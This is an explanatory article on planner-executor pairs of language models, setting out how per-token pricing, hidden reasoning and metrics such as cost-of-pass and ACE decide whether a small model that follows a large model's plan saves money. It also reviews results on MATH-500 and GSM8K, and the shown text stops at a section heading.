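# Can Small Language Models Match Larger Ones by Following Their Reasoning Plans, and at What Cost?

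## What does it mean to give a small model a plan from a larger one?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and companies sell them in a range of sizes at very different prices. A cheap model often fails on problems that an expensive one solves. One way to narrow the gap is to have the expensive model write a short note, called a plan, on how to approach a problem, and have the cheap model work out the solution and write the answer. This method is based on a guess that the hard part of many problems is seeing how to set them up, and that a good approach can be stated in a few words. Here, "small" and "large" mean the cheaper and more expensive models in a pair, so the same model can be large in one pair and small in another.

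### Why larger models cost more

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training has fixed. A small model may have a few billion of them and a large one several hundred billion. Models read and write in tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, as Modular's *How does LLM inference work* explains, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. To write one token, the hardware has to fetch the parameters from memory and carry out about two arithmetic operations for each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, treats the simplest case, a model on a single chip with short prompts, and gives the chip time per token as the larger of two quantities:

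seconds per token = max( p·N / (b·B), 2·N / C )

N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, C the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b the number of requests it serves at once. The first quantity is the time for fetching and the second is the time for arithmetic. Both are proportional to N, so doubling the size of a model doubles the chip time for each token. Prices have risen more slowly with model size. Erdil cites 2024 prices per million tokens of 20 cents for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and 90 cents for the version with 70 billion, which has nearly nine times the parameters at four and a half times the price.

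Parameter counts can also be misleading, so price is the more practical measure of size. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the computation per token depends on the parameters active for that token. However, a chip serving many requests at once still reads nearly all the model's parameters from memory.

Providers charge less for reading a prompt than for writing an answer, again because of the hardware. The chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together, so each parameter it fetches from memory serves many tokens. It has to write an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and it must fetch the parameters again for each one. According to *What is your GPU*, from the Belgian research institute imec, arithmetic is the bottleneck in reading and memory speed is the bottleneck in writing. When the chip serves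 many users together, they share each fetch of the parameters, but the chip must also read a separate store of intermediate results for each user.

Current price lists show that large models cost more than small ones, and that writing tokens costs more than reading them. *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from the AI company Anthropic, lists its strongest public model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the company's small model at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At those prices, the large model is 80 times as expensive as the small one, and writing costs five times as much as reading for both. OpenAI's *Flagship models* shows the same five-to-one ratio, with GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10.

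Having the large model write only a plan takes advantage of both gaps. If a question is 200 tokens long and its full solution is 1,000, Fable 5.2 answers it for about 4.2 cents at these prices, and Haiku 5.5 for about 0.05 cents. If Fable writes a 100-token plan and Haiku writes the solution, the pair costs about 0.6 cents, far less than Fable alone but about twelve times as much as Haiku alone. These figures exclude the hidden reasoning that many models produce before they reply. A thousand tokens of it from Fable would add another 4 cents, as much as having Fable write the whole solution.

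### Planner, executor and plan

A planner model writes the plan, and an executor model receives the task with the plan and produces the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) define a plan in *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* as a "high-level, purpose-oriented abstraction of the task that guides execution". In practice, the plan is plain text in the executor's prompt. For mathematics, the researchers instruct the planner to act as a coach and give the strategy and key ideas in one or two sentences. In a lighter version, they ask only for the goal of the problem, in one sentence.

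Other researchers give the small model more help. In *Trace-of-Thought Prompting*, McDonald and Emami (2024) ask the large model to break a problem into a list of simple instructions and tell it, "Do not solve the problem." In one of their examples, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many clips she sold in all. The table uses this problem to show the whole range of help. The outline follows theirs, and the other rows are illustrations.

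| Kind of help | What the large model hands over | What remains for the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find the total number of clips for April and May. | The method and all the arithmetic |
| Guideline | Get May's sales from April's, then combine the months. | The exact steps and the arithmetic |
| Outline of steps | Find April's sales. Halve them for May. Add the two. | The arithmetic |
| Hint | In May Natalia sold 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips. | The last calculation |
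| Full reasoning trace | 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips in May; 48 + 24 = 72 in all. | Copying out the result |
| Whole answer | 72 | Nothing |

A hint is the opening of the large model's own solution, whereas a plan describes a solution. A full reasoning trace is all the step-by-step working, normally including the final answer. The small model can then copy the answer, a problem known as answer leakage, so a high score is no longer evidence that it can carry out a plan.

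Plans can also leak answers if the planner solves the problem while planning and includes the result. To guard against this, the prompt in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) forbids the planner to give specific mathematical expressions or answers. Lee and colleagues impose no such ban, and their main example contains such a leak.

### The gold-coins problem

You have seven bags of gold coins, each with the same number of coins. You find another bag with 53 coins in it and share all the coins equally among the eight bags. You now have more than 200 coins. What is the smallest number of coins you could have had before you found the extra bag?

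Without a plan, the model in Lee and colleagues' example lets x be the number of coins in each original bag and writes 7x + 53 = 8x. The left side is correct, but the right side assumes that each bag still holds x coins after the coins are redistributed, which isn't given in the problem. Solving the equation gives x = 53, or 371 coins at the start. That total is possible, since 371 + 53 = 424 is divisible by 8, but it is far from the smallest that works.

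The plan repairs exactly this. It points out that 7x + 53 must be divisible by 8, tells the executor to require that 7x + 53 be at least 201, and asks for the smallest whole number x that meets both conditions. (It runs to three short sentences, one more than the prompt allowed.) The executor then does the algebra:

1. The total must leave no remainder on division by 8, so 7x + 53 ≡ 0 (mod 8). Since 53 leaves remainder 5, this becomes 7x ≡ 3 (mod 8).
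2. The numbers that satisfy it are x = 5, 13, 21, 29 and so on, or x = 8k + 5 for k = 0, 1, 2, 3...
3. With x = 21 the total is exactly 200, which is not more than 200. With x = 29 it is 256.
4. So each bag held 29 coins, and there were 7 × 29 = 203 coins before the find.

The small model could solve the congruence. Its mistake came earlier, when it turned the story into mathematics, and the plan did that step for it by including the expression it needed. The planner could not have given this much help under the stricter prompt, which bans expressions.

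Another of Lee and colleagues' examples gives the small model less help. Six cars arrive in order at a junction with three lanes, and the task is to count the ways they can line up so that no lane is empty. On its own, EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, a small model from LG, mistakenly treats one lane as empty and answers 729. GPT-4o-mini, a low-priced OpenAI model from 2024, supplies a guideline that names the inclusion-exclusion principle and describes its steps in words, without a formula. With that guideline and a one-sentence goal of its own, EXAONE calculates 729 − 192 + 3 = 540, the correct answer. This guideline and the text in the earlier example both count as plans, though the earlier one comes much closer to solving the problem.

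### Plans, distillation and routing

Distillation is an older way to make a small model benefit from a large one. Developers train the small model on the large one's output, a method McDonald and Emami trace to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015. Training changes the small model's parameters, so it costs money up front but helps with every later query. A plan is added to the prompt at run time and leaves the parameters unchanged, and each new plan requires another paid call to the large model. The terms overlap in the literature. McDonald and Emami call their own method "prompt-based knowledge distillation", but it involves no training, so by the usual meaning of the words it is planning.

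Routing means choosing one model for each query and sending the whole query there. A cascade instead tries the small model first and calls the large one if the first result looks unreliable. FrugalGPT (2023) does this with a small scoring program trained to guess whether an answer is right. Lee and colleagues object that in all such systems only one model works on the problem at any stage. Their system, COPE, adds plans to a cascade. The small model tries alone, then tries again with the large model's plan, and the large model takes over only if both attempts look unreliable. COPE's overall score therefore reflects both the cascade and the plans, so their effects must be separated before any gain is credited to the plans.

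The arrangement is now a commercial product. In April 2026 Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) announced a tool that lets a cheaper Claude model consult a stronger one during a task. The cheaper model stays in charge, whereas in the common design a large model splits up a job and delegates the pieces. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens of text, or 1,400 to 1,800 with the advisor's hidden reasoning, and Anthropic bills all of it at the advisor's rate. The company recommends the tool for long jobs such as programming and calls it a weaker fit for single questions, saying there is "nothing to plan". The gold coins example suggests that this is too sweeping, at least for mathematics and for small models of that generation. Most of the controlled experiments use single questions, so how far their results carry over to long tasks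 is uncertain.

### Test sets and early history

This research often uses four test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and its test portion has 1,319 of them. MATH-500 has 500 problems from the larger MATH collection, covering many topics and five difficulty levels. AIME is an American math competition for strong school students. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. IFEval measures instruction following, using requirements a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas.

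Planning grew out of attempts to make a single model reason better. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model would write out intermediate steps before its answer. This raised scores sharply, but only in models of around 100 billion parameters; smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) noticed that models often skipped steps, so they told the model to devise a plan first and then carry it out. With the same model planning and solving, GPT-3's score on GSM8K rose only slightly, from 56.4% to 58.2%, and to 59.3% with more detailed instructions. Later that year, in *First-Step Advantage*, Jain, Miller and colleagues (2023) moved to two models. They had a large model write the first step of a small model's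 solution, which could raise the small model's GSM8K score by as much as 24 points.

That last experiment offers a reason why so little help might make such a large difference. Jain and colleagues first sampled up to 35 solutions per problem from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and counted a problem as solved if any one of them was right. Mistral trailed GPT-4 by nearly 50 points on a single try, but by under 10 with 35 tries. Some of the extra correct answers will have been luck, which the method cannot rule out. Still, the small model could often find a correct solution, though rarely on its first try. Since a model builds each token on the ones before, a bad opening tends to spoil the rest. The researchers therefore had larger models write the opening, up to the first equation, and had the small models continue from there, which makes this a hint in the terms of the table above.

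The 24-point gain was for one model, OlMo-7B, which went from 13.6% to 37.9% with first steps from GPT-4. Mistral-7B gained 9 points, and Phi-3-mini, already at 77%, gained 3. When the weaker LLaMA2-70B wrote the first steps, Phi-3-mini lost nearly 2 points. Leaked answers do not explain the gains, since the first step matched the final answer only once in a check of 1,000 training problems. Still, a solved equation is a substantial part of a short problem. Some of the benefit also required no large model. When the small models began by asking themselves how to start, Mistral-7B gained 5 points, over half its gain with GPT-4's help, while OlMo-7B gained only 6, compared with 24 with GPT-4's help.

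### Help, parity and price

Results like these don't by themselves show that a cheap model with a plan can replace an expensive one, because that claim combines three separate questions.

To test whether a plan helps, researchers compare the small model with the plan to the same model without it, though a large gain may mean only that the model started low. Testing whether the plan makes the small model as good as the large one requires a comparison with the large model working alone. OlMo-7B's 37.9% looks much less impressive in that comparison, because GPT-4 solved 94.5% of the 200 GSM8K problems that McDonald and Emami gave it.

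A plan is worth using if the pair costs less than the large model alone at equal accuracy. A lower bill with worse answers is not enough to show this, nor is a matching score that took dozens of attempts. The saving also depends on the models. In the earlier example of a 100-token plan and a 1,000-token solution, if the answers are equally good, having Fable 5.2 plan for Haiku 5.5 saves about 85% compared with using Fable 5.2 alone. Having GPT-6.2 Astra plan for GPT-6.2 Sol saves about 60%, because the price gap between them is only fourfold.

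## How are cost per response and performance per dollar measured?

To check savings like the 85% and 60% above on a real system, researchers need to know the full cost of each response and have a way to weigh it against accuracy.

### The bill for one response

The bill for a planned response covers everything that each model reads and writes:

cost per response = q·L_in + p·L_out + (q + p)·S_in + a·S_out

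Here q, p and a are the numbers of tokens in the question, the plan and the answer. L_in and L_out are the large model's prices per input token and per output token, and S_in and S_out are the small model's. Instructions in either prompt add to the input tokens. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (Dong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum for hints, with the length of the hint in place of p.

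Suppose the large model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the small model costs $1 and $5. The question is 300 tokens long, the plan is 100, and a full answer from either model is 1,000.

| | Large model alone | Small model alone | Small model with plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model reads | $0.0015 | – | $0.0015 |
| Large model writes | $0.0250 | – | $0.0025 |
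| Small model reads | – | $0.0003 | $0.0004 |
| Small model writes | – | $0.0050 | $0.0050 |
| Cost per response | $0.0265 | $0.0053 | $0.0094 |

The pair costs 65% less than the large model and 77% more than the small one. Dong and colleagues show that this kind of help saves money only if the tokens the large model no longer has to write would have cost more than all of the small model's work. In the example, the large model writes 900 fewer tokens, which saves $0.0225, and the small model's work costs $0.0054, so the pair easily meets this condition.

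Models cut text into tokens differently, so a plan of 100 tokens for the planner may be more than 100 tokens for the executor. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing between models, reports that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano, even though it has the same input price and a lower output price. Qwen cost more because it split the same prompts into about twice as many tokens and also wrote more.

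The example uses round numbers for prices, though the small model's prices match those in Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku*. The table gives list prices per million tokens for several OpenAI and Anthropic models. The middle column gives the reduced rate for text that the provider has recently processed and cached.

| Model | Read | Read from cache | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
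| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

When the executor is as cheap as Luna, the planner accounts for nearly all of the cost per response, so the length of the planner's output affects that cost far more than the length of the answer does.

### Cost per correct answer

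Suppose the large model answers 74% of the questions correctly, the small model 43%, and the small model with a plan 53%. These are close to the scores Lee and colleagues measured on MATH-500 for one pair of models from 2024. Dividing cost per response by accuracy gives the cost per correct answer, about $0.036 for the large model, $0.012 for the small model, and $0.018 for the small model with a plan.

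Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, explain what this ratio means in economic terms. Let C be the cost of one attempt at a problem and R the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the model needs 1/R of them on average to get one right, so the expected cost of a correct solution is

cost-of-pass = C / R

Accuracy per dollar is the inverse of cost per correct answer. A dollar buys about 28 correct answers from the large model, 81 from the small one and 56 from the pair.

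By either measure, the small model alone is the best value, even though it gets 57% of the questions wrong. It costs a fifth as much as the large model and is more than half as accurate. At these prices, a small model that solved only 15% of the questions would tie with the large one. Si, Lee and Bastani (2026) warn in *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* that accuracy per unit of API cost may be meaningful only when the methods are about equally accurate. In their results on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, for example, a method called STEER had nearly three times the accuracy per dollar of GPT-4.1-mini alone, although it solved 30% of the problems and GPT-4.1-mini solved 43%.

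Cost per correct answer suits a user who can recognise a wrong answer and try again, as a programmer can when a test fails. If each check also takes 5 cents' worth of someone's time, the cost per correct answer rises to about 10 cents for the large model, 11 for the pair and 13 for the small model, making the large model the cheapest instead of the most expensive.

Retrying also helps less than the formula implies, because a model often fails on the same problems every time. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its average cost per correct answer is twice its cost per response, but no number of retries will solve the second half. Erol and colleagues calculate the ratio separately for each problem, so a problem the model never solves has an infinite cost. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems five times.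 At default settings, it returned the same wrong answer to one problem all five times.

Moon's figures also give the billed cost per correct answer, including the money spent on wrong answers. In July 2026, a correct answer cost $0.025 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (93% of problems solved), $0.077 from Sonnet 5 (91%) and $0.216 from Claude Fable 5 (100%). Fable's average cost per call was about twice its median of $0.105 because a few problems set off very long reasoning, so a budget based on the median would have covered only about half the bill. The most expensive single call cost $1.99.

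### Gap recovered, ACE and AIQ

Other measures use the two models working alone as fixed points. Gap recovered is the share of the accuracy difference that a method wins back:

gap recovered = (A_pair − A_small) / (A_large − A_small)

In the example, this is 10 points out of 31, or 32%. The figure is unstable when the two models' scores are close. A 2-point gap on a 500-problem test is only ten problems, so one lucky answer shifts the figure by 10 percentage points.

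Gap recovered ignores cost. Dong and colleagues therefore divide it by the matching share of the cost difference and call the result accuracy-per-cost efficiency, or ACE:

ACE = gap recovered / [(C_pair − C_small) / (C_large − C_small)]

The pair costs $0.0041 more than the small model, which is 19% of the $0.0212 cost gap between the small and large models. It recovers 32% of the accuracy gap, so its ACE is about 1.7 (32% divided by 19%).

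Sending each question at random to one of the two models would give an ACE of 1, because every extra 1% of questions sent to the large model would close 1% of both the accuracy gap and the cost gap. At $0.0094 per question, this random split would give an accuracy of 49%, compared with 53% for the plan, so the plan's ACE of 1.7 corresponds to a gain of only four percentage points. ACE also does not measure how much of the accuracy gap a method closes. A method that closed 2% of the accuracy gap for 0.5% of the cost gap would have an ACE of 4 and be almost as inaccurate as the small model.

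Many systems have an adjustable setting, such as how readily they call the large model, and each setting gives a different cost and accuracy. Average improvement in quality, or AIQ, covers the whole range. For every budget c between the small model's cost and the large model's, Dong and colleagues take A(c), the best accuracy the system can reach without going over that budget, and average the results:

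AIQ = 1 / (C_large − C_small) × ∫ A(c) dc, from C_small to C_large

AIQ is the area under the cost–accuracy curve, divided by the curve's width. In the example, the system's accuracy is 43% until the budget reaches $0.0094 and 53% from then on, which gives an AIQ of 51%. The coin toss scores higher, at 58.5%, because its odds can be adjusted to any budget and it reaches the large model's accuracy at the top of the range. Tossing the coin between whichever two of the small model, the pair and the large model suit the budget gives 60.5%. AIQ therefore penalises a method with only one setting, and it makes sense only for comparing systems built on the same two models at the same prices.

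### Minimum cost at a fixed accuracy

None of the measures so far requires the pair to be as accurate as the large model. A fairer test of matching sets the accuracy first and then asks for the lowest cost at which a system reaches it:

minimum cost at target T = the lowest C among all settings with accuracy of at least T

A system has no score if none of its settings reaches the target, however cheap it is. In the example, only the large model reaches a target of 74%, at $0.0265. By this standard, the plan saves nothing, despite its good cost per correct answer and ACE of 1.7.

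Dong and colleagues also use a lower target, 90% of the large model's accuracy. In the example that is 66.6%, which the pair still doesn't reach on its own. Choosing randomly between the small and large models for each question reaches the target at $0.0214 per question, while choosing randomly between the pair and the large model reaches it at $0.0205. Using the plan therefore saves less than 5%.

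*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict version to routing systems. It finds the single model with the best average accuracy, then the cheapest setting of each router that is at least as accurate, and counts only the money that setting saves over the single model. Several recent routers, including a commercial one, did not reliably save money by this test.

The test needs enough problems to establish that two models are equally accurate. In Moon's study, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of 30 problems (95% confidence interval 78% to 99%) and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 (88% to 100%). A set the size of AIME is too small to show whether the cheaper model matches the more expensive one or trails it by 15 points.

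### Hidden reasoning in the planner's bill

The figures so far exclude the planner's hidden reasoning tokens. Providers charge for these at the output rate, and *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI documentation that states this. If r is the number of hidden tokens, they add r·L_out to the cost of a planned response.

That term can easily exceed all the others. In tests of OpenAI's models, *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that hidden tokens often outnumbered answer tokens by more than ten to one. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across runs with reasoning models. It is therefore ordinary for a planner to reason for 1,500 tokens before writing a 100-token plan, and these figures are close to the range that Anthropic gives for its advisor tool.

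Those 1,500 hidden tokens cost $0.0375, which raises the pair's cost from $0.0094 to $0.0469 per response, or about $0.088 per correct answer. ACE falls from 1.7 to 0.16. The pair is now 77% more expensive than the large model answering directly, and it is less accurate. The two would cost the same at 684 hidden tokens.

This comparison is a little unfair to the pair because the large model answers without reasoning. If the large model also reasons for 1,500 tokens when it works alone, its cost per response is $0.064, and the pair is 27% cheaper. But that saving is much smaller than the original 65%, and a large model that reasons first would probably score above 74%, leaving the pair further behind. Using the pair also risks paying twice for the same work, since a planner that has reasoned at length may already have solved the problem.

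The obvious remedy is to switch the reasoning off, but some models don't support this. When Moon tried, Sonnet 5 accepted the request and Fable 5 returned an error.

Hidden reasoning also makes list prices a poor guide to which model is cheaper. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models in pairs on nine tasks. In 21.8% of 252 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. A later version of the study, which Moon cites, puts the share at about a third of 336 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more over all the tasks. On one AIME problem, both models found the answer by a similar route, but GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 hidden tokens and Gemini used more than 11,000. When Chen and colleagues excluded hidden tokens from the costs, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

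OpenAI makes a related argument that GPT-6 Astra can have a low cost per task despite its high price per token, because it finishes tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. The reversals show that this can happen, but in Moon's test the most expensive model per token was also the most expensive per correct answer.

A planner's bill is hard to predict even for a single question. Chen and colleagues found that the number of hidden tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when they repeated the same queries. Buyers can't easily check the count. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three proposed auditing methods in *Token Inflation* and showed that, in the most permissive setting, a dishonest provider could inflate hidden usage by an average of 1,469% without detection. Their result is not evidence that any provider does this.

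### Local hardware, stored plans and list prices

Researchers often run the small model on their own machines and count only what they pay for the large one. Lee and colleagues report "paid API cost" and put a dash for the small model's cost, while Si and colleagues list their small model's cost as 0.0. Leaving out the small model's cost in the example lowers the pair's calculated cost to $0.0040 and raises the saving from 65% to 85%.

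The omission matters more when the small model does a lot of work. In Lee and colleagues' system, COPE, the small model usually writes eight plans and eight solutions to a math problem before the system calls the large model, and up to eight more solutions afterwards. At the example's prices, eight solutions alone would cost about 4 cents, which is more than one answer from the large model. The true cost would be lower, though not zero, because the real models are further apart in size than the example's fivefold price gap suggests.

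*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) includes it by measuring how many tokens per second a chip reads and writes with each small model, calculating how long a response occupies the chip, and charging for that time at the market rent. The API bill is then added. In July 2026, an Nvidia H200 rented for $3.49 an hour, or about a tenth of a cent per second. At that rent, a local model is cheap mainly when the hardware is busy. For illustration, if the chip serves one user at 100 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer costs about 1 cent, twice the example's price for the small model's writing. If it serves many users at a combined 5,000 tokens per second, the same answer costs about 0.02 cents.

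Treating a stored plan as free causes a similar error. Reusing a plan from an earlier problem avoids paying the planner another $0.0040, but each of the plan's m uses should include $0.0040/m of the original cost. The small model must also read the plan every time. Providers charge for caching too. In October 2025, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. On Haiku 4.5, each later read cost a tenth of the normal price. A five-minute cache therefore saves money from the second use and an hour-long one from the third.

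List prices also differ from the cost of computing. OpenAI takes 30% off its standard rates for requests that can wait two hours and 40% off for those that can wait eight, although the model does the same work. It charges 10% more to keep data in a particular region. Anthropic states in its rate card that promotional prices are not list prices, so two studies of the same model can use different prices and both be accurate. Prices also change quickly between versions. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1 did.

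Customers care about price, but a study of computing efficiency should count arithmetic operations, and the two measures can favour different methods. Si and colleagues compared their routing method with RSD, which runs an extra local model to score each step of a solution. On GSM8K, their method had higher accuracy per operation (46.6 to 41.6), but RSD had higher accuracy for each cent spent on the API (100.5 to 46.1), a measure that treats the local scoring model as free. The two tests also used different large models, so the change in measure explains only part of the reversal.

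### The cost of undetected errors

None of these bills includes the harm from a wrong answer that nobody notices. If each such error costs E, then the full cost of a response is

full cost = C + (1 − A)·E

In the original example, without hidden reasoning, the expected cost per response including errors is $0.0265 + 0.26·E for the large model, $0.0053 + 0.57·E for the small one and $0.0094 + 0.47·E for the pair, where E is the cost of an error. The small model is cheapest if an error costs less than about 4 cents, the large model is cheapest if it costs more than about 8 cents, and the pair is cheapest in between. At a wage of $15 an hour, 8 cents pays for about 20 seconds of work, so the large model is cheapest if a mistake takes someone even half a minute to fix.

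Erol and colleagues account for the cost of failure differently. They let a human expert take over any problem where that would be cheaper than retrying the model, and add the expert's fee to the total cost. On two-digit addition, which every model can do, the cheapest models still have the lowest total cost. On AIME 2024, the average cost per problem is $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model with a higher price per token. The total is higher with the small model because it leaves many more problems for the expert to solve.

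## How much does a plan raise a small model's score in mathematics?

To measure the effect of a plan by itself, researchers give the executor a plan for every problem and no other help, so the large model never checks an answer or takes over. Plans from a capable planner that sees only the question typically add 5 to 12 percentage points to a small model's score. Lee and colleagues tested four pairings of a planner with a weaker executor. The executor did not match the planner's score in any of them, and the most successful plans closed a third of the gap between the two scores.

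### Plans for Llama models on MATH-500

Three of the pairings come from one experiment on MATH-500, in which Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and two open models that Meta released in 2024, Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion). They tried every combination of planner and solver, including each model planning for itself. The plans were guidelines of one or two sentences.

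| Plans from | Llama-1B's score | Llama-3B's score | GPT-4o-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 25.2% | 42.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-1B | 23.2% | 32.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3B | 26.0% | 37.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.4% | 53.0% | 76.2% |

With GPT-4o-mini's plans, Llama-3B solved 265 of the 500 problems instead of 214, and Llama-1B solved 182 instead of 126. Both gains are too large to attribute to chance. Llama-3B had trailed GPT-4o-mini by 31 points and gained 10.2, which closed 33% of the gap. Llama-1B had trailed by 48.6 points and gained 11.2, which closed 23%. GPT-4o-mini also scores slightly higher when it plans for itself, and measured against that score, the shares fall to 31% and 22%.

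Even with plans, Llama-1B did worse than Llama-3B did without them. Plans raised Llama-1B's score by 11.2 points, while switching to Llama-3B, the next model in the family, raised the score by 17.6.

The planner also has to be much stronger than the executor. Plans from Llama-3B raised Llama-1B's score by only 0.8 points, or four problems, which could easily be chance. (The paper's text attributes the 36.4% to this pair, but its table shows that the score came from using GPT-4o-mini's plans.) The executor's score fell whenever the planner was the weaker model.

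Both Llama models also did worse when they followed their own guidelines, with Llama-1B's score falling from 25.2% to 23.2%. A simpler plan, in which Llama-1B first stated the problem's goal in one sentence, raised its score from 25.2% to 30.2%. That was nearly half the gain from GPT-4o-mini's plans, and it required no call to a larger model.

In another example from the same paper, EXAONE-3.5-2.4B solved a problem after writing a goal that only repeated the question. The problem asks how many whole-number divisors a(2a + b) − 2a² + ab has, where a and b are different primes greater than 2. On its own, EXAONE correctly simplified the expression to 2ab but listed only 1, 2, ab and 2ab as divisors, missing a, b, 2a and 2b. In the second attempt, it began by writing that the goal was to find "the exact number of distinct whole-number divisors". It then treated 2ab as a product of three different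 primes and calculated 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which is correct. One example can't rule out that EXAONE would have found the answer on a second try without the goal.

### Claude plans for two 8-billion-parameter models

GPT-4o-mini was a low-priced model even in 2024, so a better planner might have closed more of the gap. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger Anthropic model from 2025, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each wrote plans of up to 100 tokens without seeing the answers. A plan gave a one-sentence strategy and the key facts of the problem. For a question about selling eggs, the strategy might be to track the eggs from start to finish, and the facts might be that the hens lay 16 a day and the family eats 3.

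The executors were Llama 3.1 8B and LLaDA-8B, which has the same number of parameters but generates text in a different way.

| Test | Executor | No plan | Haiku 4.5 plans | Sonnet 4.5 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 84.9% | 87.7% |
| GSM8K | LLaDA-8B | 75.6% | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 48.2% | 49.6% |
| MATH-500 | LLaDA-8B | 35.8% | 34.4% | 41.8% |

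Sonnet's plans raised Llama's score by 5.7 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MATH-500. The weaker Llama models gained more from GPT-4o-mini's plans, but the two studies used different planners, prompts and executors.

St Sauver did not report Sonnet's own scores, so the exact share of the gap that its plans recovered is unknown. For Llama, the share was at least 32% on GSM8K and 12% on MATH-500, the figures if Sonnet solved every problem. If Sonnet solved 95% of each set, the shares would be 44% and 13%. Even with this stronger planner, Llama failed half the problems on MATH-500.

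LLaDA is a diffusion language model. It starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, and at each step it predicts every blank at once and fills in some of them, until none remain, rather than writing one token after another. Commercial models of this type can produce more than 1,000 tokens per second on a standard data-centre chip. The drawback is that the model has to work on the end of a calculation while the beginning is still mostly blank.

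St Sauver argues that LLaDA gained 11.6 points on GSM8K, twice as much as Llama, because the plan is part of the prompt, so it is complete from the first step and every position in the answer can draw on it. Measurements of LLaDA's attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on every other, fit this account. On ten GSM8K problems, the plan made up 24% of the text but received 43% of the attention at the first step. By the last step, when the answer was nearly complete, its share had fallen to 25%.

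LLaDA's lower starting score gave it more room to improve, but that may not fully explain its larger gain on GSM8K. St Sauver tested this with a copy of Llama compressed to about 3 bits per parameter, which scored 73.2% without plans, just below LLaDA. Plans added 7.1 points, well short of LLaDA's gain, although about 5% of the compressed model's planned answers got stuck repeating themselves. On MATH-500, LLaDA and the uncompressed Llama gained about the same amount, and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three numbers to reach a target, both rose from 19.1% to 31.2%. LLaDA's way of writing may therefore explain its larger gain on GSM8K, but it doesn't make plans more useful to LLaDA in general.

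LLaDA's gains also held up when St Sauver repeated the tests with five random seeds, at 12.5 points on GSM8K and 5.8 on MATH-500. But three other plan formats, including a plain outline of steps, raised its MATH-500 score by only 0.8 to 1.8 points.

With Sonnet's plans, LLaDA came within half a point of Llama on GSM8K, and St Sauver describes the gap between them as closed. This comparison is between two small models that both had plans, so it does not show that either one matched Sonnet.

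### What the plans cost

St Sauver puts the price of a Sonnet plan at about $0.002 and a Haiku plan at $0.0006. At 20 cents per million tokens, the 2024 price for Llama 3 8B given earlier, the executor can read a 200-token prompt and write a 300-token solution for $0.0001. The Sonnet plan therefore costs about 20 times as much as running the executor.

Having Sonnet write the solution would cost even more. A 300-token solution is three times as long as the plan, so it would cost at most three times as much, or $0.006. The planned response costs about $0.0021, which is up to 65% cheaper, but the answers are likely to be worse.

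Most of the money spent on plans added no correct answers, because Llama could already solve 82% of the GSM8K problems without one. Sonnet's plans cost about 3.5 cents per additional correct answer on GSM8K and 3 cents on MATH-500, while Haiku's cost about 2.1 and 1.2 cents. Haiku was the better value for Llama on MATH-500, where its plans gave nearly 80% of the gain from Sonnet's for less than a third of the price. However, Haiku's plans lowered LLaDA's score on MATH-500.

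St Sauver also counts a plan as free at the time of use because the experiments stored each plan and reused it. Only someone who runs the same problems again would get that saving.

### Plans compared with majority voting

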